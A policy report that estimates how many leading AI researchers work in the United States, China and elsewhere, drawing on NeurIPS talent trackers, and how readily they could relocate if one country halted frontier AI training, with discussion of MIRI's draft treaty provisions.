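# Where top AI researchers train and work, and how readily they could move if a country halted frontier AI development

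## Why a national halt raises the question of where researchers are

Frontier AI development is the training of general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability. A small number of companies, usually called frontier laboratories, do this work, and most are in the United States and China. They depend on large stocks of specialised chips and on several thousand people who know how to use those chips, with data and code, to produce a working model. A halt is a binding government order to stop training models beyond a set capability or computing threshold. Advocates of a halt chiefly fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. No government had ordered a halt by early October 2026.

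If a government halted frontier AI development, the country's laboratories would stop that work, but their staff would keep their expertise, and some might take it to a country where the work remained legal. How much a national halt would slow AI development worldwide therefore depends partly on how many leading researchers work in the halting country and how many of them could and would continue elsewhere.

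### What a halt would stop

A government that wants to forbid dangerous models has to set the limit before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Drafters of halts therefore limit the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of existing models would have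 a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are lower than the amount of computation developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ban's threshold. Companies could keep running their existing models. They could also build narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, with exemptions for those that needed more computation.

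Governments could enforce such a cap through hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft explains that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC needs. Frontier training also takes thousands of chips working together, which are hard to hide. One H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, draws 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 draws 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the power lines. Scher and colleagues would require every government to register all clusters larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) within 120 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and admit inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need roughly two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

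The count of chips would be incomplete. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Article V of their draft gives governments 120 days to register the smallest clusters, but its appendix allows two years for finding them. Still, hidden chips need space and power, and they wear out, which makes them easier to control than researchers. A researcher can resign, fly out and start work at another laboratory. The old employer keeps the code and the model, but the researcher still understands how they were developed.

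What researchers know matters even if the chips stay restricted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers improve their methods. If that continued for four years, a training run at the 10^24 limit would match one of about 8 × 10^25 today. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, has an article on lowering its thresholds for the same reason. Researchers who kept improving methods abroad would therefore weaken the chip limits at home. However, in a post on countries that stay outside an agreement, MIRI expects that a state short of chips would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage this way.

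### Researchers in the halt proposals

Scher and colleagues accordingly restrict research as well as training. Article VIII of their draft covers four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered sites outside the monitored facilities
- advances in the fabrication of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

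An international technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Someone who improves training methods at a frontier laboratory would probably lose the core of the job, while a colleague who applies existing models to drug discovery could continue. Governments also could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The drafters considered remote work. In their example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and all three governments are responsible for stopping it.

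Under Article IX, each government would create or empower an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them which work is restricted, and penalise those who do it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to do restricted work, monitor their employment status, and place auditors inside former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the group is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. This rough count relies on lists of contributors to published models. Article X would protect anyone who reports a violation, including by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families and cancelling contract terms that would keep them quiet.

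None of the fifteen articles forbids researchers to leave the country or makes them ask permission to go abroad. Visa bans appear only as a way to press states or groups that pursue superintelligence regardless. Article IX of a companion version, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would have officials monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The November 2025 text mentions only employment status. Monitoring whereabouts would let officials see that a researcher had moved to a rival's laboratory, as well as that the researcher had left the old one, but it would not prevent the move.

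The second is money. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might compensate chip owners, or subsidise their electricity, in return for moving the hardware into monitored buildings. The articles contain no comparable offer for researchers who lose their work, though the drafters note that incentives could complement penalties and cite as a precedent the centre that kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs after the Cold War.

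MIRI's post on outside countries goes further on both points. It calls the problem "talent flight" and warns that even a few relocations could give programmes outside the agreement disproportionate capability. Its remedies are duties not to assist that follow people abroad, a risk of arrest for those who continue, official discouragement of travel to states outside the agreement, and funded places in safer research, which would also raise what a rival has to pay to recruit researchers. The first remedy goes beyond the text it rests on, Article VIII, which obliges governments to prevent prohibited research within their own jurisdiction. Whether that covers citizens who have emigrated would depend on the laws each country then passed. It would hardly cover foreign researchers who had gone home to a country outside the agreement, and foreign researchers make up a large part of the staff of American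 laboratories.

All these provisions assume a coalition. A country that halted alone would have no partner governments to make arrests or withhold visas. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They suggest that if the United States and China halted together without global enforcement, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Neither estimate accounts for researchers moving to the country that is catching up, which could shorten both periods.

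### Where the debate stands in late 2026

Support for some restraint has grown, but most of it is for a joint slowdown and little is for one country stopping alone. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risk, published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories.

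People inside the laboratories have asked for something milder than a national halt. "Pacing the Frontier", a short letter published on July 28, 2026, had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, later gave the number as 1,324 and listed among them Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. As Fortune (2026) quotes the letter, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development, which they think the world now lacks. They don't ask for a stop or a pause. They argue that no single company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international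 coordination to pace automated research*. In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposes three steps short of a national halt. The news agency ANI listed them as outside evaluators placed inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation.

The letter is some evidence of how willing researchers would be to move, since its signatories are among the people a halt would affect. More than a thousand laboratory employees who want the means to slow down would presumably not all rush abroad to accelerate development. But signing is easy, and a person can favour an international slowdown and still take a job in another country if the slowdown is only national.

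The form of the restraint also matters. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. Companies in several countries would keep building more capable models, but slowly, and would disclose nearly everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Most researchers could keep their jobs and would have less reason to leave. The disclosures would also spread some know-how to other countries without anyone moving. Where researchers go matters far more if one country halts completely, which makes that case harder to estimate.

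### The two quantities

Two numbers are needed to estimate how much of the world's frontier know-how a halt would idle and how much it would relocate. The first is the share of that know-how held by researchers in the halting country, where know-how means everything a team must know to train a frontier model, written down or not. The second is the share of those researchers who could and would take their work elsewhere. Multiplying the two gives the share of the world's know-how that would relocate, and subtracting that from the first number gives the share that would be idled.

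In this report, a researcher's *country of origin* is where they earned their undergraduate degree, which datasets use as a stand-in for birthplace or nationality. Their *country of work* is where they are based, regardless of their employer's nationality. A country's *retention rate* is the share of researchers originating there who now work there, and its *leaving rate* is the share of researchers working there who move abroad in a given year.

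A made-up example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose the world has 1,000 leading researchers with equal know-how, spread across country A, country B and everywhere else.

| Country of origin | Work in A | Work in B | Work elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 5 | 15 | 220 |
| B | 250 | 190 | 60 | 500 |
| Elsewhere | 150 | 5 | 125 | 280 |
| Total | 600 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |

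Suppose country A hosts 600 of 1,000 researchers and country B hosts 200. In A, 400 come from another country and have at least one other country to go to, compared with 10 in B. If all of them left and continued their work elsewhere, a halt in A would idle 200 researchers and a halt in B would idle 190, although A hosts three times as many.

Country A also keeps a larger share of the researchers who originate there. It retains 200 of 220, or 91%, while Country B retains 190 of 500, or 38%. Most of the researchers who left B work in A.

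Few real halts would come near that extreme. Suppose that in an ordinary year 12 of A's 600 researchers move abroad, a leaving rate of 2%. If a halt didn't change their behaviour, 588 would still be in A a year later. For any actual country, the number who would leave lies somewhere between the number who leave in an ordinary year and the number who have another country to go to, which is a wide range. Some researchers from B may stay because they have a house, permanent residence and a spouse with a career in A, and some from A may leave because they have an offer from abroad. Where people go also depends on which other countries halt. If A and B halted together, the 250 researchers from B who work in A would lose their most obvious destination.

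Real researchers are not interchangeable, so a headcount can badly misstate the first quantity. Analysts start with talent trackers, datasets that record where researchers who publish at selective conferences studied and where they now work. They then look inside the frontier laboratories, whose key staff may publish little, and judge how much of the know-how travels with one person and how much stays with the team, the code and the chips. For the second quantity, they can measure how often AI researchers have changed country, read the immigration laws, export rules and contracts that would help or hinder a move, and look at what scientists did in the past when their field lost support at home. Multiplying the two quantities also multiplies their errors, so an analyst whose estimates are both too high by a factor of two will overstate the know-how that moves by a factor of four.

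## Counting leading researchers by where they trained and where they work

No public register lists the world's leading AI researchers, so talent trackers rely on conference papers. The most widely quoted figures for each country's share come from three teams' analyses of papers from one annual meeting, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute that closed in 2025, covered the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist covered the 2025 conference in a March 2026 article. In September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covered the same conference with a much larger sample in the Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

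Ma and Yang find that 41% of these authors work in China and 34% in the United States. How well those figures measure the talent a halt would idle depends on how each team chose its authors and what it recorded about them.

### From papers to national shares

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives the clearest account of how to count leading researchers. The first step is to choose a conference, which determines who counts as one. MacroPolo chose NeurIPS because it is selective and its papers concentrate on neural networks and deep learning, the methods behind many recent advances. NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.7% in 2022, so MacroPolo treats researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top fifth of the field. It decided against ranking researchers by citations because survey articles attract citations easily and groups of authors can agree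 to cite one another. Citation counts also give China a substantially larger share, especially in very large sets of papers.

Next comes the sample. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, and tracing every author by hand would have cost too much. MacroPolo drew 186 papers at random and looked up all 867 of their authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. (For 2019 it had used 175 papers and 675 authors.) For each author it recorded:

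- the university and country of the first degree, which becomes the country of origin
- the university and country of graduate school, taking the highest degree the author had earned or was working towards
- the current employer or university and the country where the author is based, which becomes the country of work
- the country where that institution has its headquarters
- whether the author was still a graduate student
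- whether the institution was a company or a university

An author with a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate from Stanford, who now works in an American office of the Chinese company Tencent, has China as country of origin, the United States as country of work and China as headquarters country. If an author lists several affiliations, the email address on the paper determines which one counts.

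The country where researchers work matters most in a halt, because a government can close any laboratory on its territory, whoever owns it. The country where their employer is headquartered also matters if the order covers companies' foreign offices. An American order of that kind would apply to a Google DeepMind researcher in London, whom the tracker lists under the United Kingdom.

A country's share of work is the number of authors based there divided by the number of authors in the sample, and its share of origin is the number who took a first degree there divided by the same total. For institutions, MacroPolo instead gives each accepted paper one point and splits it equally among the authors, so a paper by one author at Tsinghua and one at Stanford adds half a point to each university.

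### Why the margin of error depends on papers

MacroPolo reports a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a share *p* estimated from *n* independent random draws, the margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 95% margin of error is widest when *p* is one half, at 0.98/√*n*. With 867 authors, that is 3.3 points. With 186 papers it is 7.2, or 6.9 after the standard correction for drawing from a pool of only 2,671. The 2019 sample, 175 papers out of 1,428, also gives 6.9 with the same correction. MacroPolo evidently, and with good reason, based its margin on the number of papers.

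MacroPolo got its 867 authors by sampling papers and including every author on them, which statisticians call a cluster sample. Co-authors tend to be alike. If a paper's first author is a doctoral student at Tsinghua, the next three or four authors probably work there too, and looking them up adds little information. Statisticians measure the lost precision with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of authors per paper (here about 4.7) and *ρ* runs from 0, if co-authors are no more alike than strangers, to 1, if they are identical in whatever is being measured. Dividing the number of authors by the design effect gives the number of independently sampled authors that would yield equally precise estimates.

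At *ρ* = 0, the 867 authors count as 867 independent observations, and the margin of error is 3.3 points. At *ρ* = 0.5 they count as about 306, with a margin of 5.6 points, and at *ρ* = 1 they count as 186, with a margin of 7.2. Many papers have authors in more than one country, so *ρ* is below 1 and 7 points is a cautious figure, though papers with very long author lists raise the true margin.

The margin of error on a change between MacroPolo's two editions is about 10 points. The fall in the American share of work from 59% to 42% between 2019 and 2022 is well outside that margin. The fall in the American share of origin from 20% to 18%, which The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* reported as a decline, could be chance. Estimates for small countries are the least reliable. MacroPolo had South Korea steady at 2% of authors by origin in 2022, while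 Ma and Yang's larger sample from the same conference put it at 4.8%.

MacroPolo did eliminate sampling error for one group, the researchers it treated as the most elite, by coding all 955 people who wrote the 190 papers that NeurIPS 2022 chose for oral presentation. But oral papers were 0.5% of submissions in 2019 and 1.8% in 2022, so MacroPolo's 2022 elite group comes from a share of submissions more than three times as large.

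### How Carnegie chose its 10,280 authors

Ma and Yang used the same conference and definitions as MacroPolo but selected authors differently. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for 2025, and Ma and Yang coded 10,280 of those authors, or 40%. The data came from OpenReview, where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI coding tools helped process the histories, and people checked the results. The study included only authors whose undergraduate and graduate records were both complete (세계일보, a Korean news report, *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*), so inclusion depended on whether authors had filled in their profiles.

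With so many authors, sampling error falls to about one percentage point, but the count may still be biased because people who keep complete profiles may differ from people who don't. Among the coded authors, 4,174 work in China and 3,514 in the United States, a Chinese lead of 660. The count omits another 15,397 authors. If the United States led among those by a little over 4 percentage points, the two countries would be level overall.

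According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, Ma and Yang acknowledge that the sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry, presumably because academics and their students submit and review papers more often and so keep their profiles current. They think this skew affects the direction of the result for Europe but not for the United States or China.

The Economist's count offers a partial check, since it sampled papers as MacroPolo had. It used 600 papers, which would give a margin of about 4 points if the draw was random. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* counts more than 4,000 authors. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that about 37% were based in China, against 41% in Carnegie's count. Chance could explain that gap. The two counts also nearly agree on the share of authors with American first degrees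 (12% and 13%) and on the share of China-educated authors who stay in China (just under 70%). They differ more on the share with Chinese first degrees, which is 51% in The Economist's sample and 57% in Carnegie's, a gap larger than the margin. Authors with Chinese degrees may complete their profiles more often, or the two teams may have treated missing degrees differently. Either way, it is safer to say that 37% to 41% of authors work in China than to treat the higher figure as exact.

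Papers list their authors' affiliations but not where those authors earned their first degrees, so only country of work can be counted in full. AI World extracted the affiliations from every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper and found Chinese and American institutions dominant, with Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs.

### The shares in 2019, 2022 and 2025

The table sets the MacroPolo and Carnegie figures side by side. All shares are percentages of the authors each team coded.

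| | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59 | 42 | 46 | 34 |
| Work in China | 11 | 28 | 27 | 41 |
| First degree in China | 29 | 47 | 46 | 57 |
| First degree in the United States | 20 | 18 | 20 | 13 |
| Authors coded | 675 | 867 | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| How authors were chosen | Random papers | Random papers | Complete profiles | Complete profiles |

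The year 2022 has two columns because Ma and Yang recoded that year's conference with their own method. They found full histories for 3,153 of its 9,617 authors, while MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) used a random sample of papers with 867 authors. The largest difference between the two, 4 percentage points in the share of researchers working in the United States, is within MacroPolo's margin of error, so the two sets of figures are consistent.

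Combining figures from MacroPolo and Carnegie can give misleading trends. Carnegie's figures show the share of leading researchers working in the United States falling by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, but starting from MacroPolo's 42% for 2022 would give a fall of 8. Mixing the two series can even reverse a trend. Carnegie's figures put the share of US-based authors with Chinese first degrees at about 32% in 2022 and 36% in 2025, a rise of 4 points. MacroPolo's figure for 2022 was 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, so comparing it with Carnegie's 36% for 2025 would suggest a decline. It is safer to use MacroPolo for change between 2019 and 2022 and Carnegie for change between 2022 and 2025.

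A country's share can also fall without researchers leaving. The number of NeurIPS authors grew from 9,617 to 25,677 in those three years. If the coded authors represent the rest, the number based in the United States nearly doubled, from about 4,500 to about 8,800, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to about 10,400.

### Where researchers from each country end up

The retention rate is the share of authors with first degrees from a country or region who work there. In 2025 it was 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea, 69% for China and 60% for Europe. China's rate was 57% in 2022. It can't have been above 38% in 2019, because 29% of authors that year had Chinese first degrees and only 11% worked in China.

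About two thirds of US-based authors took their first degree abroad, while nearly all China-based authors took theirs in China. The share of a country's researchers who trained there is its share of origin times its retention rate, divided by its share of work. This is 13 × 0.89 / 34, or 34%, for the United States and 57 × 0.69 / 41, or 96%, for China. The exact counts give 35% and 97%. The foreign-trained share in the United States has hardly changed since 2019, when it was more than two thirds according to Working Immigrants' *The global market in artificial intelligence experts* (2021).

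The published counts are also enough to reconstruct the whole pattern for 2025, in the same layout as the invented example of countries A and B earlier in this report. Figures marked "about" are based on rounded percentages or ratios.

| Country of origin | Work in the United States | Work in China | Work elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,214 | about 40 | about 115 | 1,369 |
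| China | about 1,250 | 4,056 | about 600 | 5,903 |
| Elsewhere | about 1,050 | about 80 | about 1,880 | 3,008 |
| Total | 3,514 | 4,174 | 2,592 | 10,280 |

Slightly more US-based authors have Chinese first degrees than American ones. About 2,300 people who work in the United States, 22% of the sample, come from another country, compared with 118 people, or about 1%, who work in China. The United States is therefore much more exposed than China to researchers going home after a halt, though many of the 2,300 would stay.

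The share of China-educated authors who go to the United States fell from 32% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. Ma and Yang suggest this is because jobs in China's AI industry are easier to find and American visa rules have tightened for Chinese graduate students. But the total number of China-educated authors has grown so fast that the number in the United States probably still doubled, from about 1,400 to about 3,100 when scaled up to the full conference.

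The United States and China together employ three quarters of the authors. The rest matter mainly as places where researchers might go if one or both of those countries halted. Europe without the United Kingdom has 706 authors, or 6.9%, followed by South Korea with 487, the United Kingdom with 312 and Singapore with 271. Europe loses about 260 of its own graduates to other regions and employs about 310 people from outside, a small surplus that the shortage of industry researchers in the sample could easily reverse. Two of its best-known universities, ETH Zurich and Oxford, have dropped out of the list of top institutions. (Ma and Yang discuss Oxford under Europe although their counts list the United Kingdom separately, so anyone comparing European figures should check which definition applies.)

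South Korea's share of authors by origin rose from 4.8% to 5.7%, and KAIST, its leading science and technology university, climbed from 15th to 3rd among all institutions. Korea's strength is almost entirely academic. No Korean company made the top 30, as the business daily 이데일리 reported in *한국 AI 인재 77% 국내에 남았는데”…KAIST 3위, 기업은 ‘0’* (2026). Singapore's rise also came from its universities, with the National University of Singapore moving from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th.

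Of the 411 authors who trained in India, only about 10% work there, the lowest retention rate in the data. India's share of researchers by origin also fell, from 6.2% to 4%. MacroPolo reported a higher retention rate for 2022, when a fifth of Indian researchers stayed. But if India made up about 6% of MacroPolo's sample, as it did of Carnegie's for that year, that fifth is roughly 11 people, too few to establish a trend.

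### What "net gain" measures

The Carnegie Endowment states that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025" and that China had a net loss of 1,729. The arithmetic shows that the US figure does not mean a net 2,145 leading researchers moved there that year. If it did, it would be vital to assessing a halt, since it would suggest that researchers cross borders in large numbers every year.

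세계일보 gives the American net figure as an inflow of 2,300 minus an outflow of 155. The retention rate implies that 1,214 of the 1,369 authors with American first degrees stayed, which leaves exactly 155 abroad. Subtracting the same 1,214 from the 3,514 authors who work in the United States leaves exactly 2,300. The "inflow" is therefore every US-based author with a foreign first degree, whenever they arrived. China's figures follow the same pattern. Of the 5,903 authors with Chinese first degrees, 4,056 stayed and 1,847 are abroad, and the 4,174 authors who work in China include 118 with first degrees from elsewhere. In both countries, the net figure is the number of authors who work there minus the number who took their first degrees there.

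These totals reflect moves made over whole careers, so they cannot give the rate at which researchers leave. Someone who finished a degree in Shanghai in 2004, moved to California in 2006 and has lived there ever since counts towards the American gain "in 2025". KrASIA reports a follow-up that comes much closer to a leaving rate. Of 100 Chinese researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the US in 2025.

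The ratio of 30 to 1 is also a stock, although Ma and Yang present it as the balance of talent flows between the United States and China. It compares about 1,250 Chinese-origin authors in the United States with about 40 American-origin authors in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1, with about 460 Chinese-origin authors in the United States, which implies about 10 American-origin authors in China. Two more American-origin authors in the 2022 sample would have brought the ratio below 40. Some of the American-origin authors in China may also be Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and then returned home. The drop from 46 to 30 is therefore weak evidence of any new movement of Americans to China.

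The World Bank's World Development Report for 2026 measures researchers' moves over time. According to a summary in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s AI dream is fading as top talent slips away*, South Korea lost a net 1,716 top researchers between 2011 and 2024, about 11 a month, while the United States gained about 197 a month. In Carnegie's data, only about 100 fewer authors work in South Korea than trained there. The two results are compatible because the World Bank counts moves by a larger group of researchers over fourteen years, while Carnegie takes a single snapshot of one conference's authors.

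### Where the categories mislead

Country of origin in these counts is based on where a researcher earned a first degree, not on nationality. An earlier study by other Carnegie researchers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) calls the first degree a "rough proxy" for nationality. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan counts as American, and a naturalised American who went to college in Beijing counts as Chinese. MacroPolo called 42% of top researchers "foreign nationals" working in another country, although it had recorded their degrees and not their citizenship, and MIT Technology Review (2024) described the tracker as a study of "national origin". The distinction matters for a halt because citizenship and residence decide where a person may live and which export rules apply, and no tracker records either. MacroPolo's figures for China include Hong Kong but count Taiwan separately.

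Trackers also count students, so a doctoral student at Stanford "works" in the United States. Nine of the ten top institutions in 2025 were universities, so students probably make up a large part of the sample. VnEconomy reports that Digital Science, a research-data company, found that 47% of Chinese AI researchers are still students, against 30% in Western countries. If those proportions held for Carnegie's sample, removing students would leave about 2,200 researchers in China and 2,500 in the United States, which would put the United States ahead of China. This is only an illustration, because the proportions come from a different population. A planner who wants to know how many experienced people a halt would affect should look for the student flag in the data before using the totals.

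The counts use one conference, NeurIPS, to represent the whole field. Ma and Yang kept it because it gives a consistent series over six years, but it accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, so the latest sample is drawn from a much larger group of authors than the first. Counting conference authors also favours researchers who publish. In 2022 Google ranked first among institutions, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. In 2025 Google was the only company left in the top ten, in seventh place. Some of that change may reflect laboratories that now publish little, and a halt would affect their staff first.

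Broader headcounts do not solve the problem. Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026). *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes another report that counts about 52,000 in China in 2024 and more than 63,000 in the United States. The two counts nearly agree on China but differ more than fourfold on the United States, so they must be based on different definitions of a researcher.

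Timing adds a smaller error. According to Hindustan Times, Ma and Yang record where authors work in the year after the conference, so the "2025" figures describe 2026. When people change jobs, a tracker lists them under the old employer until they update their profiles.

### A tracker that is not MacroPolo's

The worst errors come from using the wrong source. A website whose address joins the word "archive" to MacroPolo's name hosts *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled "Version 3.0". It gives 38% as the share of top researchers with Chinese first degrees, and puts 72% of those people in the United States and 11% in China, whereas Ma and Yang found 69% working in China. The site names no operator, and MacroPolo closed in 2025, so these figures shouldn't be attributed to MacroPolo. The two sources are easy to confuse because Ma and Yang also call their study version 3.0 of the MacroPolo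 series.

The site's numbers are internally inconsistent. Its heading refers to data from 2025 conferences, its findings describe 4,622 researchers at NeurIPS 2024, and its methodology attributes the same 4,622 to three conferences that together accepted 9,087 papers. That would be about one author for every two papers, whereas NeurIPS 2022 alone had 9,617 authors on 2,671 papers. Two of the site's percentages probably come from MacroPolo's figures for 2019, when 59% of leading researchers worked in the United States and 11% in China. The site gives 59% as the American share today and 11% as the share of China-educated researchers who stay in China. Whoever wrote the text may have taken the old 11% and attached it to the wrong group.

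Other publications have repeated such figures. The Indian Express' *AI race is a talent race, says expert* reported the 38%, 72% and 11% in June 2026 as MacroPolo's latest results. A month later, a policy handout from NSPC Batten (2026) repeated the 72%, crediting "one AI research tracker". Genuine figures are also misattributed. VnEconomy attributes The Economist's analysis of the 2025 conference to MacroPolo, which had already closed. Sample size is the quickest way to tell the sources apart. MacroPolo's editions have 675 and 867 authors, Carnegie's figures have 3,153 for 2022 and 10,280 for 2025, and The Economist's sample has a little over 4,000, close enough to the anonymous site's 4,622 that the two could be confused.

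The mix-up would distort estimates of a halt's effects. If 38% of the world's leading researchers had Chinese first degrees and 72% of them worked in the United States, then 27% of leading researchers would be China-educated people at American institutions. In Carnegie's counts, that group is 12%. An analyst who used the larger number would overstate the pool of researchers who might return to China after an American halt by more than a factor of two, and would wrongly conclude that China had almost no leading researchers at home for them to join.

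## Counting the people who build frontier models

Counts based on conference papers miss many of the people whose work a halt would stop. Frontier laboratories publish only part of their research, and their technical staff are a small part of the field. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff at the top AI companies at roughly 5,000, about a fifth of the number of authors at NeurIPS 2025 (25,677), and many of those staff presumably wrote no paper for the conference. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among Ma and Yang's top ten institutions or the top four in AI World's full count.

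Google's researchers do publish there, but the company's rank depends on the counting method. It comes seventh in Ma and Yang's sample but second in AI World's count of all accepted papers, behind Tsinghua University and ahead of Peking University, according to KrASIA.

### What laboratories publish and what they keep

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method. American laboratories still publish long system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests but contain little about how to build it. DeepSeek is far more open. Its V3 report gives the model's parameter count (671 billion), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments) and the chip time for the final training run (2.788 million hours on NVIDIA H800s), and anyone can download the model.

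This difference biases comparisons between countries. The Economist notes that scientists at Chinese universities often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's habit of releasing models openly may also encourage publication. It adds that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. Staff at Chinese companies do publish at NeurIPS, however. KrASIA reports that a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers in 2025.

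The bias could be large enough to change the ranking, since China leads by only about 1,600 authors across the whole conference. If 1,600 of the 5,000 laboratory staff work in the United States and published nothing at NeurIPS, and Chinese laboratories had no such staff, counting them would make the two countries level. Chinese laboratories surely have some, so the number needed is higher, but it could still be under 5,000.

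Counts that cover a whole career lean even further towards universities. *Voices of Innovation*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that about 74% of top AI researchers in the United States as of September 2022 had held university posts while publishing during the previous decade. Most were late in their careers or retired. Ranking people by citations instead of number of papers brought in more company researchers.

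Secrecy also affects how much a departure matters. Anyone can read DeepSeek's reports, so an employee who leaves DeepSeek takes less knowledge that is new to rivals than one who leaves a company that publishes little. Conference data are therefore least complete for the people whose departure would matter most.

### Other ways to count

Analysts can count laboratory staff directly using contributor lists in model reports, profiles on professional networks, company headcounts, or founders' biographies.

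Contributor lists come closest to counting the people who build frontier models, because the company itself names who worked on a particular model. OpenAI's system card for o1, released in 2024, has 265 authors, and its list for GPT-5 a year later has 483 names. But each company decides whom to credit, and its criteria can change. Zegart and Johnston, whose study of DeepSeek's staff appears below, found that DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people from its business, compliance, data annotation and design teams without making them authors. Later papers listed 40 of them as authors. Some of the growth in DeepSeek's author lists, from 86 in January 2024 to 197 in December, therefore came from broader criteria for authorship rather than from hiring. The lists also don't show where anyone lives or studied.

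Profiles on LinkedIn and similar sites fill that gap, since people enter their own degrees, employers and cities, but coverage is uneven. Some staff at secretive laboratories keep no public profile, and LinkedIn closed its mainland Chinese service in 2023, so a search finds far more of the staff in San Francisco than in Hangzhou. Job titles also don't always distinguish researchers from engineers, because OpenAI and Anthropic call many of both "member of technical staff".

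Headcounts are easy to find but hard to interpret. A company's total includes sales staff, lawyers and recruiters, and companies rarely break it down by country. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are parts of much larger firms, so their totals also depend on which teams the analyst counts. The US government publishes the number of H-1B work visas it approves for each employer, but that leaves out people on other visas, permanent residents and naturalised citizens.

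Journalists often use founders' biographies because they are public and nearly complete. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes magazine's 2025 list of top AI start-ups, or 60% (*Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI*, 2025). The share of founders who are immigrants could be much lower, because a company counts if even one of its founders is an immigrant. If each company had three founders, each with an independent 26% chance of being an immigrant, about 60% of companies would have at least one immigrant founder (1 − 0.74³ ≈ 0.6). Most of the 42 companies also build products on other companies' models, and some of the founders counted no longer work at the companies they founded. Two of the three immigrant founders IFP names for OpenAI, Elon Musk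 and Ilya Sutskever, had left by the time it published.

### One contributor list, step by step

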